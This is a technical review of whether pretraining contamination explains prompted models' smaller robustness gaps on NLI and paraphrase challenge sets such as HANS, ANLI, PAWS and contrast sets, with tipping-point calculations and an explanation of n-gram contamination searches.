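# Pretraining contamination of challenge sets in robustness comparisons of prompted and fine-tuned models

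## Challenge sets, prompted models and prior exposure

A challenge set is a test set built so that a language model relying on a known shortcut fails it. Researchers often use challenge sets to compare fine-tuned and prompted models. A fine-tuned model's weights have been adjusted on labelled examples of the task, often hundreds of thousands of them, while a prompted model has had no such training and works from an instruction or a few solved examples in its input. Prompted models often lose less accuracy than fine-tuned ones between ordinary test items and a challenge set. They may be more robust, or the smaller drop may come from contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. The best-known challenge sets have been on the public web since 2019 or 2020, and developers train newer models on web text. The fine-tuned baselines are often older models whose training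 data predates the sets.

Most of these sets test natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) gives an example from MNLI, a crowdsourced collection with 392,702 training pairs. The premise is "You outwitted me", the hypothesis is "You have never outwitted me", and the label is contradiction. The label follows from the meaning of the two sentences, but a model could also get it from the word "never" alone, if negation words are common enough in the contradictions it was trained on. That would be a shortcut, a rule that gives the right label on most items from one source without depending on what makes the label right.

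An ordinary test set does little to expose a shortcut, because it comes from the same source as the training data and has the same regularities. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) cite the example of SNLI, an older NLI collection, where the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment items in either the training set or the test set.

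### Building the sets

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) goes after shortcuts based on word overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched the MNLI training set for items whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. They counted 2,158 where the label was entailment and 261 where it was not, so "overlap means entailment" is a good bet on MNLI. They then defined three versions of the bet, each a special case of the one before:

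- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This fails on "The senators were helped by the managers", which does not entail "The senators helped the managers".
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The managers near the scientist resigned", which does not entail "The scientist resigned".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree. This fails on "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not entail "The senators ran".

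For each version of the heuristic, they wrote five kinds of sentence pair on which it gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. A program then filled each kind with 1,000 combinations of words from a small vocabulary, producing 30,000 items in thirty subcases. Half are labeled entailment and half non-entailment (HANS merges "contradicts" and "leaves open"). The items are less varied than their number suggests. Zhou and Tan (2021), in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, split HANS into 118 templates, and the items they generated from these templates average 8.8 tokens for the premise and 4.4 for the hypothesis.

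Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in ANLI without templates. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed each worker a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a model would misclassify. The model answered immediately, and the worker kept trying until the model erred or the attempts ran out (five in round 1, ten in later rounds). Other people then checked the label. Round 1 used BERT-Large, and rounds 2 and 3 used groups of RoBERTa models that had also trained on the earlier rounds. Passages came from Wikipedia, with news, fiction, transcripts and how-to articles added in round 3. In one round 2 item, the passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the label is contradiction.

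ANLI's three test splits, of 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items, contain only verified model errors. BERT-Large therefore scores zero on round 1 by construction, and the RoBERTa groups scored about 20 per cent on their own rounds, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. This selection biases ANLI against the models that later served as fine-tuned baselines, even if no newer model ever trained on an ANLI item.

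PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) swapped words within real sentences, using a language model to keep the results natural. This produced pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Swapping mostly yields non-paraphrases, so Zhang et al. balanced the labels by also translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which mostly yields paraphrases with a different word order. Five people judged each pair. The Wikipedia part has 8,000 test pairs, but PAWS-QQP, the part built from Quora questions, has only 677 pairs for evaluation.

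To build contrast sets for ten existing datasets, Gardner and colleagues had experts, in most cases the original dataset's creators, make small edits to test items that usually change the correct label. In one review from the IMDb sentiment set, a film that "fails miserably" to connect with its audience becomes one that "creates a deep connection", and the label changes from negative to positive. The sets are small, with 488 edited items for IMDb and 339 for the yes/no question set BoolQ. The experts worked without a model in the loop, so contrast sets are not biased against particular models as ANLI is. Gardner and colleagues also warn that the sets have only negative predictive power. Failure shows that a model draws the line between labels in the wrong place, but a model can succeed without drawing it correctly, since nobody can write every possible edit. Good scores by prompted models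 are therefore weaker evidence than bad scores by fine-tuned ones, even before considering contamination.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and the robustness gap

Fine-tuning and prompting both start from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict missing or following words in a large body of text. To fine-tune BERT, McCoy, Min and Linzen added a small classifier with three outputs and trained it on three passes through the MNLI training set, adjusting the weights of both the classifier and BERT. Prompting does not change the weights. The user gives the model the premise and hypothesis with a question such as "Does the first sentence imply the second?" and takes the answer from the words the model produces next. The prompt may begin with some solved items (few-shot prompting) or include none (zero-shot prompting).

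It is reasonable to expect prompted models to be more robust, because fine-tuning on MNLI lets a model learn the dataset's shortcuts from hundreds of thousands of examples, rather than the eight it might see in a prompt. However, the usual comparison also changes the pretraining data, since the prompted model is pretrained on a larger and newer collection than the fine-tuned one.

The usual measure is the robustness gap:

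robustness gap = accuracy on the in-distribution set − accuracy on the challenge set

An in-distribution set comes from the same source as the training or demonstration examples. The first BERT model tested on HANS scored 84 per cent on MNLI, its in-distribution set, and averaged about 55 per cent over the six equal parts of HANS. Its scores were near-perfect on the parts where the answer was entailment and between 4 and 16 per cent on the parts where it was not.

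A small gap between MNLI and HANS accuracy can come from a weak model. A model that guesses at random gets 33 per cent on MNLI, which has three labels, and 50 per cent on HANS, which has two, so its gap is minus 17 points. Single runs are also unreliable. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT a hundred times, changing only the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, but accuracy on one simple HANS subcase, in which the subject and object are swapped, ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

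### Release dates and training dates

| Set | Paper online | Form of the official files |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | February 2019 | Plain text and JSON lines, with the label spelled out in every row |
| PAWS, Wikipedia part | April 2019 | Tab-separated text, label 0 or 1 |
| PAWS-QQP | April 2019 | An index file, from which users rebuild the pairs with the original Quora data |
| ANLI | October 2019 | Zip archive of JSON lines |
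| Contrast sets | April 2020 | Downloads from the AllenNLP website |

Google released BERT in October 2018, after pretraining it on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. All four sets came later. Facebook released RoBERTa in July 2019, after pretraining it on much more text, including news articles up to February 2019. ANLI and the contrast sets were not yet public then. HANS is less clear-cut because *Right for the Wrong Reasons* went online on 4 February 2019, but a data file of sentences about senators and managers is unlikely to appear among news articles. It is therefore roughly true that these two encoders had no prior exposure to the sets.

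Web-trained models have pretraining data collected after some or all of the challenge sets became public. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a filtered copy of the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google trained its T5 models on C4. At the time of the snapshot, HANS had been public for two months, and the ANLI hypotheses were not yet public. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, trained partly on Common Crawl text from 2016 to 2019. HANS and PAWS became public in that period, as ANLI possibly did, but none of the contrast sets did. Meta's Llama 3 70B has pretraining data up to December 2023, when all four had been public for more than three years. Dates also don't rule out prior exposure for baselines built on recent encoders such as ModernBERT, which was released in December 2024 and trained on two trillion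 tokens of web pages, code and scientific text.

A release date can show only that exposure was possible. According to Dodge and colleagues, a dataset can end up in a web crawl because its makers took it from web text or because someone uploaded it afterwards. An uploaded file's format affects whether its contents reach the training data. C4's filters drop any line that does not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. A raw row of HANS ends in a template name, a row of PAWS in a 0 or 1, and a row of ANLI in a closing brace, so the filter would have removed all of them but kept an article that quotes the same sentences. Text extracted from web pages would also normally miss the contents of a zip archive. Copies in other formats can avoid these problems. Several contrast sets, for instance, are also in a bundle of question-answering datasets that TensorFlow's *unified qa* page offers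 as plain pairs of input and output text.

### Four grades of exposure

"The model has seen the test set" can mean several things. The table below distinguishes these meanings, with the HANS item about the senators and the ANLI item about melee weapons as examples.

| Grade | What the training data contain | HANS item | ANLI item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-text exposure | The passage behind the item, but not the item | Does not arise: a program generated the sentences | The Wikipedia passage on melee weapons |
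| Input exposure | The full input without its label | Both sentences | The passage and the hypothesis |
| Labelled exposure | The input with its correct label | Both sentences and "non-entailment" | The passage, the hypothesis and "contradiction" |
| Near-duplicate exposure | A paraphrase, or an item from the same template | "The tourists were thanked by the lawyers", paired with "The tourists thanked the lawyers" | The same passage with "Melee weapons work well both up close and at a distance" |

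Older and newer models differ little in their exposure to the source texts of challenge sets. BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so its training data probably included many of the passages used in ANLI and the sentences used to build PAWS. This exposure shouldn't help much, because the test input includes the passage anyway.

Researchers disagree about whether exposure to inputs alone counts as contamination. Dodge and colleagues say it does and note that it could make few-shot and zero-shot results misleading. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define contamination as leakage that gives a signal for the correct label, which generally excludes inputs alone, although they expect some benefit from familiarity with the text. The narrower definition fits challenge sets better, because the wording of a HANS item suggests entailment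 whether or not entailment is the correct label. Training on the senators' two sentences many times without a label still gives a model no evidence that the obvious answer is wrong.

Labelled exposure is the most damaging grade because a model that has seen the answer can pass by recall, and its score then doesn't show whether it uses the shortcut. How easily the model could use the label depends on the format. HANS writes "non-entailment" in full beside the sentences. The sample row in the *Adversarial NLI* repository gives the label only as "c", but adds the writer's reason for it in plain English. For the melee item, that reason contains the whole argument: these weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat and not for ranged combat.

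With a templated set, training on labelled near-duplicates can distort results almost as much as training on the test items themselves. The HANS release includes a second file of 30,000 labelled items from the same thirty subcases, none of them identical to a test item. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added these items to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT again, its accuracy on the non-entailment parts of HANS rose from between 4 and 16 per cent to 100 per cent. A search of that training data for exact copies of the test items would have found none.

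Some of what BERT learned was specific to the templates. Further runs left some subcases out of the added data. BERT still scored 100 per cent on subject-object swaps when trained without them, but 0 per cent on the subcase that includes the senators example, probably because the data still contained passive sentences with the opposite label. These results come from fine-tuning, where each example directly trains the model to predict a label. In pretraining, the same examples would be a tiny fraction of billions of words, and their effect could be far smaller.

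ANLI and contrast sets are harder to leak in this way. A labelled paraphrase of the melee hypothesis would reveal the answer to that item and perhaps to a few others on the same passage, but not to the rest of the set, because the items don't share a template. For a contrast set, the most likely near-duplicate in pretraining data is the original test item, which usually has the opposite label. IMDb, for example, was built from web text, and a model that had memorised an original film review as negative would tend to label the edited, positive version negative. Its in-distribution score would rise and its contrast-set score would fall, so it would look less robust than it is.

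## Published comparisons and how much exposure would overturn them

The case for prompted models relies heavily on *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, in which Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) compared code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model they treat as a version of GPT-3, with BERT, RoBERTa and other fine-tuned baselines. For most tests, they put 16 solved examples in the prompt, drawn at random from the baselines' training data. A HANS question, for example, followed 16 items from MNLI. No model received examples from the challenge set itself.

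Besides HANS, PAWS and contrast sets, they used AdvGLUE and MRQA. AdvGLUE consists of altered items from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. Attack programs made slight changes to the items, and people then filtered the results. MRQA has six reading-comprehension datasets for training and six from other sources for testing. The test datasets are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training examples, but nobody built them to defeat a particular shortcut. Each MRQA prompt contained eight examples, and the score is F1, which gives partial credit to answers that share words with the correct one.

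| Training source → test set | Fine-tuned baseline | Gap | code-davinci-002 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI → HANS | RoBERTa: 89.1 → 77.1 | 12.0 | 77.6 → 75.3 | 2.3 |
| QQP (Quora questions) → PAWS | RoBERTa: 89.0 → 39.5 | 49.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 | 9.8 |
| GLUE → AdvGLUE | RoBERTa: 91.7 → 51.7 | 40.0 | 84.2 → 69.3 | 14.9 |
| BoolQ → its contrast set | RoBERTa: 86.1 → 71.1 | 15.0 | 85.5 → 80.0 | 5.5 |
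| IMDb → its contrast set | BERT: 93.8 → 84.2 | 9.6 | 94.1 → 93.6 | 0.5 |
| MRQA source → target (F1) | RoBERTa: 81.6 → 62.1 | 19.5 | 79.8 → 77.2 | 2.6 |

The prompted model has the smaller gap in every row. On HANS, though, RoBERTa is more accurate, and code-davinci-002's gap is small because its MNLI score is low, 11.5 points below RoBERTa's. The gap also looks smaller because HANS has two labels and MNLI has three, so guessing is more accurate on HANS. Measured as a share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, code-davinci-002's accuracy falls from 66 per cent on MNLI to 51 per cent on HANS, and RoBERTa's from 84 to 54. The prompted model still loses only about half as much, but its raw gap of 2.3 points overstates its robustness.

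Its HANS score is also very uneven. On items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, its accuracy is 96.9 per cent for lexical overlap, 53.7 per cent for subsequence and 42.2 per cent for constituent. Where the subsequence and constituent shortcuts give the right answer, its accuracy is 84.0 and 87.2 per cent. The HANS file contains all three kinds of item, and a model that had memorised the whole file should not do well on one kind and badly on the others, so the uneven score is mild evidence against large-scale recall.

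Si and colleagues did not test for contamination. They leave open in their limitations section whether the small gaps come from prompting, the training data, the training objective or the architecture. OpenAI never published the model's training data, but its documentation gave June 2021 as the cut-off. HANS, PAWS and the contrast sets were public by then. AdvGLUE went online in November 2021, so if the cut-off is right, pretraining could have included the original GLUE items but not the altered ones.

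Si and colleagues also gave the same number of examples to text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. It scored 72.4 on QQP and 42.4 on PAWS, hardly better than RoBERTa, so prompting a very large model is not enough to get the newer model's PAWS result. The newer model could be ahead because of better data, training on code or exposure to PAWS, and we cannot separate these explanations using these scores.

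The number of examples in the prompt also matters. With four examples, code-davinci-002 scored 78.2 on QQP and 80.5 on PAWS, a gap of minus 2.3 points, compared with 9.8 points when the same model, with the same pretraining data, was given 16. Most word-swapped pairs are not paraphrases, so a model that answers "no" more often could gain on PAWS and lose on QQP without getting better at reading word order.

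### When exposure shrinks the gap

Suppose that exposure adds some points to a model's in-distribution score and some to its challenge score. Then:

observed gap = gap without exposure + points added in distribution − points added on the challenge set

Exposure therefore makes a model look more robust only if it inflates the challenge score by more than the in-distribution score. Exposure to HANS shrinks the gap between the MNLI and HANS scores, while exposure to MNLI widens it. MNLI is likely to leak, since it is older than HANS and, as *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) points out, widely distributed. If recall had added 9.7 points to code-davinci-002's scores on both sets, its true gap would still be 2.3 points.

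Equal leakage of both test sets usually still shrinks the gap between them, because recall only helps on items that the model would otherwise miss, and a challenge set has more of them. Suppose a model would score 85 per cent in distribution and 55 per cent on the challenge set without exposure. If it recalls a fifth of the items it would otherwise miss on each set, its scores rise to 88 and 64 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. In general, if the model recalls the same share *q* of these items on both sets, the observed gap is (1 − *q*) times the true one.

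### The tipping point

The same reasoning gives the amount of recall that would overturn a result. Let *a* be the accuracy a model would have without exposure, and let it answer from memory a share *q* of the items it would have missed. It then scores

observed = *a* + *q*(1 − *a*), so *q* = (observed − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

Setting *a*, the prompted model's accuracy without recall, to a value at which its advantage disappears gives the tipping point. On PAWS, code-davinci-002 scored 0.737 and RoBERTa 0.395. If code-davinci-002 would have been no more accurate than RoBERTa without recall, it must have recalled at least (0.737 − 0.395) / (1 − 0.395), or 57 per cent, of the items it would otherwise have missed.

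The target can also be the gap between MNLI and HANS scores. RoBERTa's gap is 12.0 points, and code-davinci-002 scored 77.6 on MNLI, so a HANS score of 65.6 would give code-davinci-002 the same gap.

| Set | Observed score | *q* to match RoBERTa's accuracy | *q* to match RoBERTa's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 73.7 | 57% | 60% |
| AdvGLUE | 69.3 | 36% | 45% |
| BoolQ contrast set | 80.0 | 31% | 32% |
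| HANS | 75.3 | Already below RoBERTa | 28% |

The PAWS result would take the most recall to explain away. If recall is unrelated to item difficulty, *q* is also the share of the whole set that the model remembers, so the model would have to remember about 380 of the 677 pairs in PAWS-QQP. The BoolQ contrast set result is much less secure, because the prompted model's lead of 8.9 points amounts to about 30 of the 339 edited items.

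The calculation treats both scores as exact and the baseline as unexposed. It also assumes that a recalled answer is always correct, which is doubtful for contrast sets, where a model may recall the original item's label instead. The gap column further assumes that the model recalls no answers on the in-distribution set. If it does recall some, matching RoBERTa's gap takes more recall on the challenge set than the table shows.

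The share of test items that leaked into the training data may be larger or smaller than *q*. Models memorize only some of their training data, so for sets without templates, such as contrast sets, the leaked share would probably have to be larger than *q*. For HANS, it could be far smaller, or even zero, if the model trained on labelled near-duplicates. *q* for HANS is therefore best read as the share of errors removed by exposure to either the test items or near-duplicates.

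The HANS results for each part do not rule out a recall rate of 28 per cent. If recall were equally common in every part, code-davinci-002 would have scored about 20 per cent without recall, instead of 42.2, on the items that defeat the constituent shortcut. That is not absurd, since it is a little above the range of scores for the first BERT model tested on HANS.

### Stronger fine-tuned baselines

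All of these tipping points depend on the baseline. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, 2023) reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairs of a training set and a test set meant to probe robustness. They then fine-tuned 19 models, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, on the training sets.

In 14 pairings, at least one model scored above 90 per cent in distribution and lost no more than three points on the out-of-distribution set. Gupta and colleagues argue that more work on those pairings would probably teach little about robustness. Many of the challenge sets remained hard. Among models that scored at least 85 per cent in distribution, the best score was 50.9 on PAWS-QQP and 49.6 on the third round of ANLI.

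On other sets, the best fine-tuned models match or beat code-davinci-002:

| Set | Best fine-tuned model in Gupta and colleagues | code-davinci-002 in Si and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 68.9 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 64.7 |
| IMDb contrast set | 95.7 | 93.6 |
| BoolQ contrast set | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| PAWS | 50.9 | 73.7 |

The HANS figures for code-davinci-002 are averages of its scores on entailment and non-entailment items. With these baselines, recall of only about 3 per cent would erase its lead on the BoolQ contrast set, and it has no lead in accuracy on HANS or IMDb. On PAWS, the recall needed to erase its lead drops from 57 to 46 per cent, which is still high.

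The table somewhat favours fine-tuning, because each score is the best of up to 19 models and different models may hold the record in different rows. Some of these models are also newer than BERT and RoBERTa, and may have been exposed to the challenge sets too. Still, the HANS and contrast-set results are hard to read as evidence of a general advantage of prompting. Gupta and colleagues caution against robustness research that uses only BERT-era models as baselines. They also prompted Mistral-7B with a few examples and found that it failed most of the NLI challenge sets, even though it scored below 70 per cent on the ordinary NLI sets.

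*When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) fine-tunes BERT on MNLI for the usual three epochs, but notes that training for more than ten significantly improves BERT's HANS score. A published gap between prompted and fine-tuned models therefore depends partly on how long the researchers trained the fine-tuned model.

### Holding the pretrained model fixed

A cleaner way to compare the methods is to prompt and fine-tune the same pretrained model, so that both start from the same exposure. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) did this with RoBERTa-large. They put a blank between the premise and hypothesis, and took the label from whether the model preferred "yes", "maybe" or "no" in the blank. They tested the model this way before any training on the task, and again after fine-tuning it in the same format on 512 examples per label.

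Fine-tuning raised the model's MNLI score from 51.1 to 84.3 but lowered its HANS score from 62.6 to 54.8. Similarly, F1 rose from 35.4 to 82.1 on QQP and fell from 51.8 to 29.6 on PAWS. After fine-tuning, median accuracy was below 10 per cent on HANS items where lexical overlap is misleading and 100 per cent on the matching entailment items.

Recall is a very unlikely explanation, because RoBERTa's pretraining data predates PAWS and almost certainly lacks HANS. So in this model, fine-tuning itself caused the drop. Utama and colleagues partly reversed it by penalising the model for moving its weights far from their pretrained values, which brought HANS back up to 60.2 but lowered MNLI by 1.6 points. Even before fine-tuning, though, the model had only a modest ability, since its 62.6 on HANS was 12.6 points better than guessing.

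Fine-tuning on very few examples can leave a model relying on shortcuts. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large in a prompt-like format on 16 MNLI examples per label. The model scored 98.7 per cent on HANS items where the shortcuts work and 7.4 per cent where they fail, so the format evidently did not keep it from relying on them. Kavumba and colleagues call such models "prompt-based", but this report counts them as fine-tuned baselines because their weights changed.

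Results differ for larger models. In 2023, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that Si and colleagues had compared GPT-3 with a model about 500 times smaller. Mosbach's group tested seven sizes of OPT, a family of Meta models trained on the same data. They prompted or fine-tuned the models with 16 examples and repeated each test with ten different draws of examples. The examples came from MNLI without its "neutral" items or from RTE, a smaller NLI set with two labels, and the challenge set was the lexical-overlap part of HANS.

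| Models compared | Lead of fine-tuning on HANS, RTE examples | Lead of fine-tuning on HANS, MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both 6.7 billion parameters | 12 points | 9 points |
| Both 13 billion | 11 points | 8 points |
| Both 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |
| Prompted 30 billion, fine-tuned 350 million | −9 points | −7 points |

At equal size, fine-tuned models score as well as prompted ones or better. The last row follows the design of Si and colleagues by comparing a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one, and prompting appears to lead by seven to nine points. Differences in exposure cannot explain this, because all the OPT models have the same pretraining data. Mosbach and colleagues found similar results with Pythia, whose models also share training data. The fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model led its prompted counterpart by six points.

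These scores come from fine-tuning checkpoints that Mosbach and colleagues chose by in-distribution accuracy. When they chose by HANS accuracy instead, even some smaller fine-tuned models did well, but this uses the challenge set to pick the model.

The experiment is weaker evidence about code-davinci-002 than it might seem, because OPT is hard to prompt well. With MNLI examples, only the largest model generalised to HANS, and only in four runs out of ten. On the Quora pairing, most models, prompted or fine-tuned, did no better than always giving the more common answer. Si and colleagues' strongest result, the one on PAWS, therefore has no matched comparison.

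*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) provides some evidence that prompting can have an advantage when contamination is impossible. Its experiments used datasets built to be separate from anything in pretraining, and models received the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Models generalised more flexibly from prompts overall, though fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relation they had learned if it was part of a larger body of knowledge. This supports the idea that the method matters, but the task was to draw inferences from new information, which differs from resisting a word-overlap shortcut.

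### Shared exposure and unequal benefit

Prompting and fine-tuning may not benefit equally from leaked challenge data, even when they start from the same pretrained model and therefore the same exposure. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may overwrite a remembered label along with other knowledge from pretraining. Prompting leaves the memory intact, and a prompt that resembles the format of a leaked file may even help the model retrieve the label. In that case, prompting would look more robust.

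Fine-tuning on MNLI could also have the opposite effect, because it trains a model to produce NLI labels, which might make memorised HANS labels easier to recall. Both possibilities matter for OPT, which Meta released in 2022, but not much for RoBERTa. Larger models also memorise more, so a comparison across sizes is unequal even when the training data are identical.

With its weights fixed, Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, scored 51.6 per cent on HANS with no examples in the prompt, 60.0 with one and 73.2 with several. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, never did substantially better than chance, however many examples it was given. Megatron-Turing NLG's developers had removed passages from its training data that shared runs of words with their test tasks. That filter and the near-chance score without examples make direct recall of HANS unlikely.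 They do not rule it out, because without examples the model strongly favoured one of the two labels, and such a bias can hide what a model has learned.

Megatron-Turing's score of 73.2 is close to code-davinci-002's 75.3, but its test was easier because the examples in its prompt came from HANS itself. The developers chose them from different subcases than the test item. When they dropped this restriction, accuracy rose substantially as they added examples. Prompted models can evidently pick up the regularities of a set from the prompt, much as fine-tuned models do from training data. The developers concluded the same, and did not regard prompting as an automatic solution to overfitting to a narrow set of examples.

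A comparison can also keep the method fixed and change the pretrained model. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned OPT and the newer OLMo 2 on 128 MNLI examples and tested them on several sets, treating each set as a two-label task.

| Fine-tuned model | MNLI | HANS | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 89.0 | 59.3 | 53.0 | 48.6 |
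| OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters | 87.4 | 61.5 | 68.3 | 66.9 |

OLMo 2 and OPT are nearly level on MNLI, but OLMo 2 leads by 15 points on ANLI and 18 on PAWS. People have credited this kind of advantage to prompting, but neither model was prompted here. Newer pretraining produced the lead, either because it made OLMo 2 a better model or because the pretraining data included ANLI and PAWS. By the tipping-point formula, recall would explain the whole lead only if OLMo 2 had recalled the answers to 33 per cent of the ANLI items it would otherwise have got wrong, and 36 per cent of such items on PAWS.

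Boglioni and colleagues ran two contamination tests, which were mostly inconclusive, though they saw no sign that the models had memorised the challenge sets outright. The scores are averages of three runs, which sometimes varied widely. They also found that performance on one challenge set does not reliably correlate with performance on another after controlling for in-distribution accuracy, so a result on PAWS should not be treated as a measure of general robustness.

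### Items selected against the baselines

Adversarial selection can produce a gap between models' scores without any contamination. Suppose models A and B each get 80 of 100 items right, with unrelated errors, and a test-maker keeps only the 20 items that A got wrong. A now scores zero and B scores about 80 per cent, although neither is more robust. A model similar to A, such as A retrained from a different starting point, would score in between because it shares many of A's errors.

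ANLI and AdvGLUE both involve this kind of selection, with BERT-type models in A's position. AdvGLUE's items come from attack programs that keep editing a text until the model changes its answer, as Gupta and colleagues describe for five common attacks. Such edits can also change the correct answer. When Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel attacked MNLI items, the correct label had changed in about 40 per cent of cases for three of the attacks. AdvGLUE's human filtering is meant to catch items whose correct label has changed, but it does not remove the selection against particular models.

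The AdvGLUE scores reported by Si and colleagues look much like what selection would produce. Two other fine-tuned models, ALBERT and DeBERTa, score 92.2 and 92.9 on the unaltered items, within about a point of RoBERTa's 91.7. On the altered items, they score 61.6 and 62.1, some ten points above RoBERTa. Better robustness may explain part of this gap, but so may their differences from the models that were attacked. If DeBERTa is the baseline, the recall needed to cancel code-davinci-002's lead on AdvGLUE falls from 36 per cent to 19. That lead is also concentrated in a few tasks. On the altered items from MNLI and QNLI (which tests whether a sentence answers a question), the two models are within a point of each other.

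In late 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared eight prompted models with fine-tuned RoBERTa models on ANLI. They gave the prompted models an instruction without solved examples. The table shows five of the eight.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI, average of three rounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 56.1 | 31.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 37.4 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 27.7 |
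| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering | 71.8 | 77.9 | −6.1 |

The RoBERTa row combines two models. The MNLI score comes from a base-sized model, and the ANLI score comes from the large model that Nie and colleagues released, which had been trained on ANLI's training items. The Grok scores come from only 400 items per task. Even so, the gap varies widely among prompted models. OLMo 3 7B has a larger gap than RoBERTa, so a recent, prompted model does not necessarily have a small gap. It also matches a fine-tuned model on MNLI without any examples in its prompt. This may be because its training data included labelled MNLI items, which would widen its gap.

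GPT-4o would have to have recalled the answers to 35 per cent of the ANLI items it would otherwise have got wrong for contamination to explain its whole lead over RoBERTa. For Qwen3.8-27B, the figure is 44 per cent. Both figures overstate the contamination needed, because models related to RoBERTa were used to choose the items, and part of RoBERTa's deficit would therefore exist without any recall. HANS, PAWS and the contrast sets do not have this problem, because their items were not selected according to whether a particular model got them wrong.

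## Searching pretraining data for challenge sets

The tipping points give the share of answers a model would have to remember for contamination to explain its lead. Searching the pretraining data for the test items is the most direct way to check whether that much recall is possible. Outsiders can search the public collections that developers used for other models, but not the training data of code-davinci-002, which are private. Several developers have reported searches of their own private data.

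### How an overlap search works

A copied test item may differ from the original in capitals or punctuation, and it may sit in the middle of a long web page. Researchers therefore tend to look for n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens (the words and word pieces into which a model divides text). A typical search has four steps:

1. Normalise the text by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation.
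2. Cut each test item into all its n-grams. A text of *w* words has *w* − *n* + 1 of them, or none if it is shorter than *n* words.
3. Look up each n-gram in an index of the training data.
4. Compute a contamination score for the item from the matches, and flag the item if the score exceeds a threshold.

With *n* = 4, the premise of the HANS item about the senators, "The senators were helped by the managers", has four n-grams. If the training data include the sentence "Local firms were helped by the managers of the fund", two of these n-grams match, "were helped by the" and "helped by the managers". The hypothesis, "The senators helped the managers", has two n-grams, and neither is in the training sentence.

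Whether this item counts as contaminated depends on the last step, and developers have used very different rules for it. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) describes several. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged any item with at least one matching n-gram, so it would have flagged this one. For PaLM, Google required matches for more than 70 per cent of an item's n-grams, so it would not have flagged this item, where only two of six match. Another option is to count the words that matching n-grams cover, which gives five of twelve, or 42 per cent. Any flag would be a false alarm, since the training sentence has nothing to do with HANS.

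A larger *n* prevents false alarms of this kind but can make the search miss real copies. With *n* = 8, a search that treats the two sentences separately finds no n-grams in the item, because its premise has seven words and its hypothesis five. The item would score zero even if the training data contained the whole HANS file.

### The clean subset and the estimated performance gain

The items that a search does not flag form the clean subset. Comparing the model's accuracy on this subset with its accuracy on the whole test gives an estimate of how much contamination helped:

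estimated performance gain = accuracy on the whole test set − accuracy on the clean subset

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 items correctly. A search flags 200 items, and the model got 160 of those right. It then got 540 of the 800 clean items right, or 67.5 per cent, and the estimated gain is 2.5 points. If *f* is the share of items flagged, the same quantity is

*f* × (accuracy on flagged items − accuracy on clean items),

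which here is 0.2 × (80 − 67.5). The gain can be large only if the search flags a good part of the test and the model does much better on that part.

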